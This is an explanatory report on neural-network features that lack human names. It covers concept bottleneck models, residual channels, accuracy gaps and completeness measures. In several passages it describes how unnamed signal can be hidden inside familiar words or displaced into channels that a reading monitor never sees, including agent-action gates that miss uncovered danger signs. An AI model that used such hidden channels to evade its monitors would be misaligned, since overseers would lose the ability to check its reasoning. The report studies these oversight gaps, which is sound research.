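# What happens to useful model features that have no human word

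## What does it mean for a useful feature to have no human word?

Neural networks learn to predict by finding patterns in data, without a list of which patterns they may use. A network can predict well from a pattern its users have no word for. But people who want to understand or check a network mostly work with words. They make it predict through a list of named attributes, turn its internal workings into sentences, or read the reasoning it writes before it answers. The question is what happens to the unnamed pattern when everything has to be put into words.

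Bird classification is a common example in this field. The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, which crowdworkers labelled for 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier built around only the 112 attributes that at least ten species share. If two sparrow species differ most clearly in the texture of their back feathers, a network that predicts species directly from photographs can rely on that texture. But if the network must choose the species from a list of attributes that doesn't include the texture, it has no attribute with which to pass that information on, even though the texture is visible in the photograph and useful for telling the species apart.

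A *feature* is a pattern in the input, or in a model's internal state, that the model can use to predict. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature mathematically as any function f that turns an input x into a number, and calls it useful if that number correlates with the right answer. With two possible answers, y = +1 or −1, and f scaled to have mean zero and variance one, f is useful if the average of y·f(x) stays above some positive threshold. This definition makes no reference to people, so how furry an animal looks counts as a feature, and so does a faint pixel pattern that no one can see. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers reserving the term for properties that people understand, but rejects this as too narrow because AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical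 structure that nobody understands yet.

A *concept* is a feature that people have named and can recognise, such as a striped back. Some researchers also speak of "machine concepts" that no human has, but this report calls those features until somebody names them. A *vocabulary* is the set of named concepts, or the whole natural language, that people either make a model work with or use to explain it.

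### Three ways to lack a word

Often the word exists, but the people who built the model left it off their list of concepts. Koh and colleagues also built a model that grades arthritis from knee x-rays, using ten of the 18 clinical findings in the data. They dropped cysts, a finding radiologists have a word for, because almost no x-ray in the collection showed any. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of an animal classifier that must recognise reptiles without the concept "scales", and argues that gaps like this are the normal case. Labels cost money, and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a future task will need. The remedy for an *unlisted* feature of this kind is to add the word and pay for the labels.

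Other features have no established word, though a phrase or a new term could describe them. This report calls such features *undescribed*. The best-known examples come from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal state for patterns that human games lack, and concluded that it has some knowledge that chess players lack but can learn. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should coin words for undescribed features. They largely accept that existing language can describe such features at length, but argue that a concept that takes a paragraph to mention is too clumsy to use. For example, if we had to describe a house every time we referred to one, it would be hard to talk about a houseboat.

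The hardest case is a feature that people cannot perceive or apply at all. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists cannot do better than chance. The words "male" and "female" name the answer, but doctors don't know the pattern that reveals it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that standard image datasets are full of such *imperceptible* features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether noise-like patterns are useful in the way ordinary image features are, because if they were, we would expect a network to learn good general representations from them alone. This doubt applies less to the retinal pattern, which tracks a real property of the patient.

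People may be unable to apply even a common word to a particular input. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generate pictures of cartoon robots and can lower the resolution to a point where a machine still detects the type of mouth but a person doesn't. People know what a mouth is but couldn't apply the word to those pictures. This is why the definition of a concept requires recognition as well as a name.

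The boundaries also change. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reported that clinicians were unaware of any distinct retinal differences between the sexes. Yet *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* judges sex from features that eye doctors already measure, such as the angle of the blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. These measurements did less well than deep networks had done on other collections of photographs, so they may account for only part of the signal. But people could always perceive that part and just hadn't combined the measurements to judge sex.

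Most experiments on named concepts test only features left off a list, not features that have no word. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers in this line of work since 2020, and 72 of them use the bird dataset, whose attributes all have English names. To study what happens when concepts are missing, researchers typically delete some. For instance, *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cuts the bird list from 112 concepts to 22, and a similar list for 50 kinds of animal from 85 to nine, but every deleted concept had a word. Such results show how a short list affects a model, and applying them to features that nobody can describe takes a further argument. When a list is incomplete but nobody has cut it, the missing features could be of any kind, and we can't tell which from the model's accuracy alone.

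### How a model works through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* makes a network base its answer only on scores for named concepts. The first part of the model, g, takes an input x and produces one score for each concept, ĉ = g(x). The second part, f, sees only those scores and produces the answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). For a knee x-ray, g scores concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f turns the scores into a grade of severity. Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network into a bottleneck model by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept, then penalising the network in training when a unit's score differs from the human label for its concept.

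How closely the scores match the concept labels depends partly on how the two parts are trained. In *independent* training, f learns from the true concept labels and receives g's scores only when the model is in use. In *sequential* training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores. In *joint* training, both learn at once, and the objective is the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts. If λ is small, the scores can drift away from the labels whenever that improves the answer.

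The model can also either round each concept's score to yes or no before passing it to f (a *hard* concept) or pass on the probability or some other continuous score (a *soft* concept). The choice matters a great deal because a soft score can carry information beyond the concept's true value, which researchers call *leakage*. For example, f might receive a "brown" score of 0.91 for one brown wing and 0.97 for another, and the gap may have nothing to do with brownness.

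Because f's only input is the scores, a person can change them before f computes the grade. If the radiologist can see that what the model scored as a bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can set that score to zero and have f recompute the grade. This is called an *intervention*. It changes a value inside the model but not the knee itself, so it shows how the model uses the concept, not what causes arthritis. The procedure is less exact with soft concepts. For birds, Koh and colleagues could not enter "yes" or "no" directly, so they set the score to the 95th percentile of its training values for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no".

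Skirzyński and colleagues point out that bottlenecks are also used in systems where a language model answers a fixed set of questions and a rule turns its answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next action. The questions are the concepts, so a danger sign that no question covers has no concept to represent it, like the sparrow's feathers.

### Looking for features inside a model

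At each layer (and, in a language model, at each position in the text), an ordinary network's internal state is a long list of numbers, called *activations*, rather than a set of named scores. Elhage and colleagues work from the hypothesis that features correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, so that a feature is present to the degree that the activation points in its direction.

If that is right, a simple tool should be able to find them. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Training a probe changes the probe's own weights but not the model's. Researchers use a probe to test whether information about some factor is present at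 that point in a form that a linear classifier can use.

A probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, warn that a probe may pick up only a correlation between the activations and the property. Training a probe also requires someone to label examples as having the feature or not, which makes it awkward for finding features that have no name. But one can always train a probe to predict the answer itself, and see whether the activations hold more information about it than the named concepts would explain.

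### Measuring what the names leave out

We can define "more than the named concepts would explain" exactly using *mutual information*, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer Y in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information between the answer and the input X is I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), the uncertainty before seeing the input minus the uncertainty after.

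Now suppose you already know the true value of every named concept, C. What the input can still add is

I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C).

This is the *signal outside the vocabulary*. Take four equally likely species, so that H(Y) is two bits. Wing colour, the only concept on the list, narrows the four to a pair, leaving one bit of uncertainty. If every photograph shows the feather texture that separates the pair, the photograph removes that last bit, and the signal outside the vocabulary is one bit. If the texture is on the bird's back and half the photographs show only the front, the signal falls to half a bit. Bottleneck models implicitly rely on a complete concept list, and Espinosa Zarlenga calls a list complete for a task when this signal, I(Y;X|C), is close to zero.

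The definition depends heavily on the words "true value". The crowdworkers who labelled the birds often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most labels for that species supported, even if a particular bird was young, female or half hidden by a branch. With labels made this way, the 112 attributes identify the species perfectly, which is why Marcou and colleagues treat the full list as complete. H(Y|C) and the signal outside the vocabulary are then both zero, whatever the photographs contain. This completeness comes from the labelling, so it isn't evidence that 112 words capture everything useful in a picture of a bird.

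A model may still use unnamed features when I(Y;X|C) is zero. Our two sparrows might also differ in crown colour, which is on the list. Given the true crown colour, the texture adds no information. But the model has to work out the crown colour from the photograph, and it may rely on the texture to do so if the texture is easier to detect. I(Y;X|C) describes only the data and the list, so it doesn't show how a given model uses them.

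### Suppressed, hidden or displaced

When a model has to work through a vocabulary, the signal outside it can meet one of three fates.

- It can be *suppressed*, meaning that it no longer reaches the prediction: the classifier passes on hard scores for wing and beak, and mixes up the two sparrows.
- It can be *hidden*, meaning that it travels inside named concepts or ordinary words: the score for "brown wing" creeps up whenever the feather texture is present, and the second part of the model picks the species from the difference.
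- It can be *displaced*, meaning that it travels through another channel: the designers let a few unnamed numbers run alongside the concept scores, and the texture reaches the answer through those.

A feature can be split among all three. The same distinctions apply when the vocabulary is all of English and the model outputs sentences instead of scores.

Useful features with no human word matter most to anyone who supervises a model by reading. A *monitor* is a person or another model that reads text about a model, or text the model wrote, to judge what the model is doing. If the unnamed signal is suppressed, the monitor misses nothing that drove the answer, but accuracy falls. The lost accuracy can itself be a safety problem when the missing feature was the warning sign.

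With hidden signal, the monitor reads familiar words in their usual sense, while the model responds to something else in them. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) reports that asking a language model for "a lack answer" made its answers much shorter. A reader who knows English would not guess that "lack" meant "brief". When there is hidden signal, accuracy may look excellent, but correcting a concept can have unintended effects because the correction overwrites any other information the score carried.

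With displacement, the words are accurate but incomplete. The bird's wing really is brown, and the score reflects only that. But the answer also depends on numbers the monitor never reads, so correcting a concept may not change the prediction. Reading the words more carefully would not help this monitor. It might help one faced with hidden signal, if it included checking what the words do inside the model.

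## How much accuracy is lost when a model may use only named concepts?

One way to find out what a vocabulary leaves out is to train two models for the same task, one that can use anything in the input and one that can use only named concepts, and compare their accuracy. The difference is the *accuracy gap*. Published gaps run from slightly below zero, where the restricted model does better, to nearly 70 percentage points. Only part of this spread reflects useful features missing from the vocabulary. The gap also depends on how well the restricted model detects the named concepts, how it combines them, and how much unnamed information gets into the concept scores.

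### From hand-labelled birds to generated lists

On the birds, with 112 concepts, Koh and colleagues' unrestricted network identified 82.5% of test photographs correctly. Their bottleneck models reached 75.7% with sequential training, 76.0% with independent training and 80.1% with joint training, which lets the concept scores drift away from the labels. On the knee x-rays, with ten concepts, the sequential and joint models were more accurate than the unrestricted one. Their typical error (the root mean square) was 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for the unrestricted model.

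The bottleneck models may have done better on the x-rays because their training included a radiologist's judgement of ten findings for every image. A fair comparison would therefore give the unrestricted model the concept labels too. Koh and colleagues trained such a network to predict the concepts alongside the answer, without making the answer depend on them. Its error on the x-rays was 0.425, close to that of the bottleneck models. On the birds its accuracy was 83.8%, which widens the gap there between the unrestricted and bottleneck models.

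They also worked out a simple linear case in which the concepts are all the answer depends on, apart from noise. With k concepts, d input dimensions, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the answer, the ratio of the two models' excess errors (the error above the best achievable) satisfies, for large training sets,

excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

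With ten concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and concept noise a tenth as large as the answer noise, the bottleneck model has at most a tenth of the excess error of a model without a bottleneck. A short list of relevant, low-noise concepts can therefore help when data are limited.

Labelling every training image is expensive, so later researchers looked for ways around it. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a network that already exists. For each concept they use 50 pairs of images, with and without it, to find a direction in the network's activations, and then measure how far each new image points that way. A sparse linear classifier, in which most weights are zero, predicts the answer from these measurements. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 concepts. They then replaced the example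 images with 527 short descriptions, which they turned into directions using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Accuracy rose to 60.0%. (Adding an unnamed path beside the 170 concepts brought it to 68.0%.)

A model limited to eight dermatological concepts distinguished malignant from benign skin lesions almost as well as the original network. It scored 0.947, against 0.963 for the network, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On a second collection of skin images, a model using the same eight concepts scored 0.736 against 0.821, so a list that is nearly sufficient for one dataset may fall well short on another.

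The next step was to have a language model write the list of concepts. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. CLIP then scored the pictures for each phrase, so nobody had to label the concepts by hand. The model reached 65.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 824 phrases. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it reached 71.95% with 4,505 phrases, compared with 76.13% for the unrestricted network. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) uses more text, with 500 GPT-3 sentences for each class. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which draws its concepts from the network's own representations, reports an average accuracy 0.41 points below that of a linear probe.

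On CIFAR-100, the accuracy gap between the concept-based models and the same unrestricted network shrank from 18 points to 10 to 5 as the list grew from 170 concepts to 527 to 824. Some of this improvement may have come from changes in method, or from the extra numbers a longer list gives the model, which can carry information that none of the words describe. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that the longer lists named most of what the short one missed.

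### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) removed one of these differences by giving every model the same list. It compared a bottleneck model trained on the datasets' own concept labels with models that learned the concepts from a vision-language model such as CLIP. In one task, the models had to spot a red pill in computer-drawn scenes, using 42 concepts for shape, colour and so on. The model without the true labels scored 0.96 on the answer, where 1 is perfect, and the model with them scored 0.99. On the concepts, they scored 0.31 and 0.99. With the birds and their 112 attributes, the scores were 0.68 and 0.69 on the species, but 0.25 and 0.91 on the attributes. Guessing normally scores 0.5 on this concept measure, so it is safer to rely on the contrast than on the low figures.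 A model can evidently get the answer right from concept scores that barely match the concepts they are named after.

Debole and colleagues didn't include an unrestricted model, so their results compare concept models with each other and don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using only named concepts. Several of the models did worse on the birds than in their original publications, which had used generated lists of up to ten thousand concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that a longer list preserves more information about the answer even if its entries mean nothing. Consistent with this, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, got over 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet using random strings of letters as the concepts.

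*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap. It compares six kinds of bottleneck model, three with hard concepts and three with soft ones. On the birds, the hard models reached 72–73%, level with the unrestricted network's 73%. PartImageNet is a much harder test, because it has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all coarse parts that many classes share. There the hard models reached 9–10%, compared with 77% for the unrestricted network. The hard models got 98% of the concept values right, so poor detection can't explain the gap. The soft models reached 71–75% with the same 40 concepts.

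| Comparison | Task | Named concepts | Unrestricted model | Named concepts only | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Birds | 112 | 82.5% | 75.7–80.1% | 2.4–6.8 |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 170 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 18.1 |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 527 | 70.1% | 60.0% | 10.1 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 65.1% | 5.0 |
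| Oikarinen and colleagues | ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.13% | 71.95% | 4.2 |
| Alshami and colleagues | Birds, hard concepts | 112 | 73% | 72–73% | 0–1 |
| Alshami and colleagues | PartImageNet, hard concepts | 40 | 77% | 9–10% | 67–68 |
| Alshami and colleagues | PartImageNet, soft concepts | 40 | 77% | 71–75% | 2–6 |

The measured loss depends heavily on the choice of unrestricted model. For the birds alone, that model's accuracy ranges from 61.2% in the work of Yuksekgonul and colleagues to 82.5% in that of Koh and colleagues. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, show how misleading a mismatched comparison could be. They use a vision-language model to write several captions for each picture, then delete the class names and train a classifier on the text alone. It identifies 76.9% of the birds, more than the unrestricted network of Alshami and colleagues.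 This is because the model that writes the captions is far larger, not because a caption contains more information than the photograph it describes. Cagliyan and colleagues caution against direct comparison with methods that use other image models.

The same problem affects the evidence on text. Wang (2026), in *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces*, had a language model score customer-service dialogues on ten named dimensions, such as the stage a refund had reached. A simple classifier that saw only those scores identified the customer's intent in 47 of 54 test dialogues, while one that used weighted word counts identified it in 36. The named dimensions appear to raise accuracy by 20 points, but a large language model did the scoring, and the word-count classifier had only 60 training dialogues. A proper comparison would have the same language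 model name the intent directly. *AnyBottle* (2026) makes a better comparison because each restricted model learns from an unrestricted teacher, and it reports matching or exceeding the teacher's accuracy across six image and two text datasets. However, it discovers its concepts in the data and names them afterwards, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose with a vocabulary that people had fixed beforehand.

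### When is a list of concepts complete?

A list is complete when the signal outside the vocabulary, I(Y;X|C), is zero or close to it, but nobody can read this quantity off a dataset, because it depends on the best possible prediction from the input. Researchers therefore usually estimate completeness from accuracy. In a method by Yeh and colleagues that Lee and colleagues describe, a small neural network receives only the concept scores and tries to classify the image. The usual score then sets chance at 0 and the unrestricted model at 1:

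completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of unrestricted model − chance).

*Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports completeness scores relative to an unrestricted baseline in this way.

It makes a big difference whether "accuracy from concepts" means the true values or the model's own scores. Alshami and colleagues trained a classifier on the true values of PartImageNet's 40 concepts, and it reached only about 12%. Chance is 0.6%, so the list is about 15% complete. If we use the best soft model's 75% instead, the same 40 words come out 97% complete. (Alshami and colleagues also report a measure called "output completeness", which tracks how fast accuracy falls as they remove a model's most influential concepts. It shows whether the model relies on a few concepts or many, and can't reveal that one is missing.)

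A completeness score based on accuracy can miss signal from unnamed features, even with true concept values. In a made-up task, each bird belongs to one of two species and has two binary features. C is a striped back, which is on the list of named concepts, and U is a feather texture, which isn't. The features are independent, and each is present in half the birds. The table gives the probability that a bird belongs to the first species (Y = 1) in two versions of the task.

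| Striped back (C) | Texture (U) | P(Y=1), texture changes the guess | P(Y=1), texture changes only the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Yes | No | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| No | Yes | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the case where the texture changes the best guess, a striped bird belongs to the first species 60% of the time, the average of 0.95 and 0.25, and an unstriped bird does 40% of the time. Guessing from stripes alone is therefore right 60% of the time at best. With both features, the best guess is right with probability 0.95, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.95 in the four rows, or 85% on average. Using only stripes loses 25 percentage points of accuracy and gives a completeness score of 0.29. The texture adds about 0.42 bits of information about the species beyond what the stripes provide.

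Where the texture changes only the confidence, stripes alone give 80%. Adding the texture gives 95%, 65%, 65% and 95%, which also averages 80%, so the gap is zero and the completeness score is 1. Yet learning the texture reduces the uncertainty about the species from 0.72 bits to 0.61 bits, so U carries about 0.11 bits. Accuracy stays the same because the texture never changes which species is more likely. But knowing the texture could matter a lot to someone who acts only when at least 90% sure, because they could then act on half the birds instead of none.

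A zero gap in accuracy therefore does not show that nothing is missing. It would help to also compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the right answer. In this example, the average of −log₂ of that probability would be 0.72 bits for an ideal model limited to stripes and 0.61 bits for one that also had the texture. Real models are not ideal, so the difference between their averages is only an estimate and can be too high or too low.

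### What makes the gap too wide or too narrow

We can split the gap into two parts if we also know how accurate the restricted model would be with the true concept values:

gap = (unrestricted accuracy − accuracy from true values) + (accuracy from true values − accuracy from the model's own scores).

The difference between unrestricted accuracy and accuracy from the concepts' true values reflects missing concepts and any weakness in the part of the model that combines the concepts. The rest of the lost accuracy is what the model loses by getting concepts wrong, minus whatever it gains from leakage.

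Skirzyński and colleagues could measure both parts of the loss with their cartoon robots, because they had written the rule that assigns each robot to one of two types. The unrestricted network reached 88%. A bottleneck model using the seven concepts in the rule reached 84.5%, which rose to 92.0% when they corrected every concept prediction. No concept was missing from the list, so the 3.5-point gap was due to wrongly predicted concepts. In particular, the model did no better than chance at detecting whether a robot had knees.

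Another test used a list that annotators might write after seeing only some of the robots. It named six foot shapes, but 40% of the test robots had feet of another shape, and the list could not record whether those feet were pointy or flat. Accuracy was 77.6%, which is 10.4 points below the unrestricted network. Misread concepts accounted for 8.1 of those points, since correcting every concept raised accuracy to 85.7%. The remaining 2.3 points greatly understate the accuracy lost to the missing foot concept, because the unrestricted network was itself well short of the best achievable accuracy. With every concept corrected, the full list did 6.3 points better than the incomplete one.

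Errors in detecting concepts also lower accuracy on the bird photographs, even though the labelling leaves no signal outside the named concepts. Koh and colleagues' independent model got 3.4% of concept values wrong, about four of the 112 attributes in each photograph, and its accuracy was 6.5 percentage points below the unrestricted network's. Small error rates are especially harmful when every concept must be right. Skirzyński and colleagues built a second test in which a model checks a completed Sudoku using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. If each detector independently errs 1% of the time, at least one will be wrong on 24% of valid boards. If each errs 3% of the time, that rises to 56%.

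A *final layer too simple for the task* can widen the gap even if the model detects every concept perfectly. Suppose that a bird belongs to the first species if it has a striped back or a yellow crown, but not both. The two concepts determine the answer, so the list is complete. But if all four combinations are equally common, a linear classifier can reach at most 75% accuracy, because it can get only three of them right. Subtler differences in architecture may have a similar effect. On Pascal-Part, a dataset with four concepts for every class, the three hard models of Alshami and colleagues had the same list and nearly the same concept accuracy, but scored 52%, 58% and 70% on the task. Missing concepts can't explain these differences, because all three models used the same list.

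Limiting the number of weights also reduces accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues allowed only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, to keep the explanations short. When they put the same limit on the unrestricted ImageNet network, its accuracy fell from 76.13% to 74.35%, so sparsity could account for 1.8 of the 4.2 points the concept model lost. On CIFAR-100, the limit lowered the unrestricted network's accuracy by almost 12 points to 58.3%, below the concept model's 65.1%. We therefore can't simply subtract the loss from sparsity and attribute the rest to the vocabulary. Perhaps a classifier with about 30 weights per class works better with phrases written for those classes than with the network's original units.

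*Leakage* works in the opposite direction, and PartImageNet shows how completely it can cover up a deficient list. For the best soft model, the gap splits as follows:

77 − 75 = (77 − 12) + (12 − 75) = 65 − 63 = 2.

A model that uses only the true values of 40 named parts to tell 158 kinds of object apart is 65 points less accurate than the unrestricted network. Using soft scores for those parts instead narrows the gap to 2 points, because the scores also carry almost all of the signal that the names leave out. The 2-point gap therefore understates how much accuracy is lost when a model uses only the named concepts.

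A vocabulary can also close the accuracy gap by including the names of the classes the model must predict. If "house sparrow" were on the list, the model could recognise a house sparrow from that concept alone. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore delete phrases that are too similar to the class names, and Cagliyan and colleagues also remove terms for the wider groups that the classes belong to.

The accuracy gap is still useful for deciding whether to replace one particular model with another, since it measures how much accuracy would be lost on that task. Using it to measure unnamed signal requires a more careful comparison, with true concept values, a final layer flexible enough to combine them, and a strong unrestricted model with access to the same training labels. If a large gap remains under those conditions, as it seems to on PartImageNet, it is good evidence that the concept list leaves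 out something useful. A small gap is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because unnamed features may affect only the model's confidence, or the unrestricted model may have failed to find them. The features missing from a list may also have ordinary names, like colour and surface pattern, which PartImageNet's list of parts leaves out.

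## What travels through a channel that has no names?

When a list of concepts is too short, model builders can lengthen it or let some unnamed numbers reach the prediction alongside the named scores. These numbers form a *residual channel* (also called a side channel), an unlabelled path from the input to the answer. The channel often recovers most of the lost accuracy, but someone who inspects the named scores then sees only part of what produced the answer. The rest might be a feature that has no word or a second copy of the named concepts, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

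### Ways to build the channel

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that many of these designs share one form. One part of the model predicts the concepts c from the input x, another predicts the channel's contents z from the same input, and a final part predicts the answer y from both. Summing over all values of c and z,

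p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c,z).

The designs differ in what z is and how it combines with the concepts. In a *hybrid post-hoc* model, z is a correction that the model computes from the original network's activations and adds to the score from the concepts. This correction recovered most of the accuracy that a model with 170 concepts had lost on CIFAR-100. A *concept residual model* instead feeds the concept scores and a vector of unnamed numbers into one neural network, so the effect of a concept can depend on the unnamed numbers.

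In a *concept embedding model*, the channel is harder to spot. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, z₁ for when the concept is present and z₂ for when it is absent. The model uses the concept's score s to blend them into s·z₁ + (1−s)·z₂, and predicts the answer from the blends. Each vector belongs to a named concept, but it can carry any information from the image that helps predict the answer.

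The channel can also be very narrow. A *concept memory reasoner* learns a set of logical rules about the concepts, and its channel only selects which rule to apply to a given image. A person can read the selected rule but can't see why the neural network selected it. Debot and Marra point out that in a related design, which composes a new rule for each image, the rule could simply be "yes", in which case the channel would determine the answer without using the concepts.

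### Correcting a concept when the channel stays the same

Suppose a model scores a sparrow's back as unstriped, and a birdwatcher corrects the score. In a hybrid post-hoc or concept residual model, the correction changes that score but not the unnamed numbers, which still fit a bird with an unstriped back. If the final part of the model relies mostly on those numbers, the correction may not change the answer.

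Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models, which Marcou and colleagues introduced, let the correction update the channel too. For each image, the model predicts a joint Gaussian distribution over the logits of the named concepts and of some unnamed units. (A logit is a score that converts to a probability, with zero meaning 50%.) The distribution includes a covariance, which describes how the unnamed logits tend to move with the named ones. If someone corrects the concept logits from their predicted mean μ_c to new values z_c, the mean of the unnamed logits moves from μ_r to

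μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c),

where Σ_cc is the covariance among the concepts and Σ_rc the covariance between the unnamed units and the concepts.

For example, suppose "striped back" has a mean logit of −1 and a variance of 1, an unnamed unit has a mean logit of 0.2, and their covariance is 0.5. The birdwatcher's correction sets the stripe logit to 3, which is 4 above its mean, so the unnamed unit's mean rises by 0.5 × 4 = 2, to 2.2. A unit is on 55% of the time at a logit of 0.2 and 90% at 2.2.

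Marcou and colleagues tested the design on the bird and animal datasets after cutting their concept lists. Every concept-based model in the table below used a linear classifier to predict the answer.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier given the true concept values | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Stochastic model with named concepts only | 49.0% | 68.4% |
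| The same with 20 unnamed units | 68.2% | 91.8% |

Twenty unnamed yes-or-no units added 19 points on the birds and 23 on the animals. On the animals, the model with the channel also beat a classifier that had the nine concepts' true values, so the channel must have supplied something that a linear classifier couldn't get from those values.

Corrections still worked, though this depended on how the model was trained. When Marcou and colleagues corrected all 22 bird concepts, accuracy rose above 90%, which is higher than the true concepts gave on their own. They had added a term to the training objective that penalises wrong answers after all the concepts have been corrected and the unnamed units updated. With this term, the model responded to corrections about as well with 500 unnamed units as with 20, whereas a 500-unit model trained without it hardly responded.

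The update can only be as good as the covariance behind it. Marcou and colleagues note that concepts and unnamed units may vary together across images but have little covariance within a single image, in which case a correction barely moves the channel. The update could also be wrong for an unusual bird, because it moves the unnamed units towards what usually accompanies a striped back. The birdwatcher can't notice this error because the units have no names.

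### How often does the channel decide the answer?

To measure how much a model relies on its channel, Debot and Marra run it twice on every input. The second time, they replace the channel's contents with something that doesn't depend on the input, such as the average over the training set. The *Sidechannel Independence Score* (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two answers agree:

SIS = (1/n) · (number of inputs with the same answer in both runs).

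A score of 1 means that disabling the channel never changes the answer. With 1,000 test inputs, the inequality that Debot and Marra use to bound the sampling error gives a 95% margin of 4.3 percentage points either way. (They print a margin of two points, which is too narrow.)

Debot and Marra tested five designs on two datasets. CelebA contains about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled with attributes such as blond hair. They used three attributes ("male", "young" and "attractive") as the answers to predict and the rest as concepts, which are not enough to determine those answers. In MNIST-Addition, the model predicts the sum of two handwritten digits. The concepts identify both digits, so they fully determine the sum. In both cases the models passed on hard concepts, so extra information could not travel inside soft scores.

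Models trained only for accuracy had low scores. This is unsurprising on CelebA, where the concepts are incomplete. But scores were also low on MNIST-Addition, even in designs with a final network flexible enough to add two digits. Ordinary training rewards a correct sum equally whether the model computes it from the named digits or from unnamed numbers, so it doesn't push the model to use the named digits.

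Debot and Marra then trained the models with a penalty for any difference between their predictions with and without the channel. The flexible models learned to add the digits accurately with almost no reliance on the channel. On CelebA, the most accurate model with a linear final layer reached 84.75% accuracy when trained with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Several of the unpenalised model's largest weights for the answer "young" belonged to unnamed numbers, while the penalised model's large weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair.

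So a model can use a channel heavily even when it hardly needs it. But we can't take the 0.19-point difference as the value of everything CelebA's concept list leaves out, because Debot and Marra picked the most accurate penalised model, which may still have used its channel to some extent. In their other CelebA results, accuracy falls as they reduce reliance on the channel.

The score counts only changes in the answer, so it would miss the feather texture that alters a model's confidence in a species but never its best guess. In that case, SIS would be 1 even though the channel carried 0.11 bits about the species. A low score may also overstate a model's reliance on the channel, because an average of many vectors can be an input that the final network was never trained on, and the network may respond erratically. The penalised models learned a suitable replacement during training, so the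 comparison is somewhat unfair to the unpenalised ones.

### Combinations of named concepts

The most useful result for interpreting a residual channel is an example in which the concepts leave nothing out. Recall the species whose members have a striped back or a yellow crown, but not both, which a linear classifier can't pick out from those two concepts. Debot and Marra use this logical operation, called XOR, to show what a channel can add. Suppose the channel carries two numbers:

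- z₁, which is 1 if the back is striped and the crown is not yellow,
- z₂, which is 1 if the crown is yellow and the back is not striped.

Now the linear classifier only has to check whether z₁ + z₂ is above one half, and it classifies every bird correctly. The signal outside the vocabulary is still zero, but the answer comes entirely through the channel. If we disable the channel, the model gives every bird the same answer. With all four combinations equally common, SIS is then 0.5, which is as bad as it would be for a channel full of features that nobody could describe.

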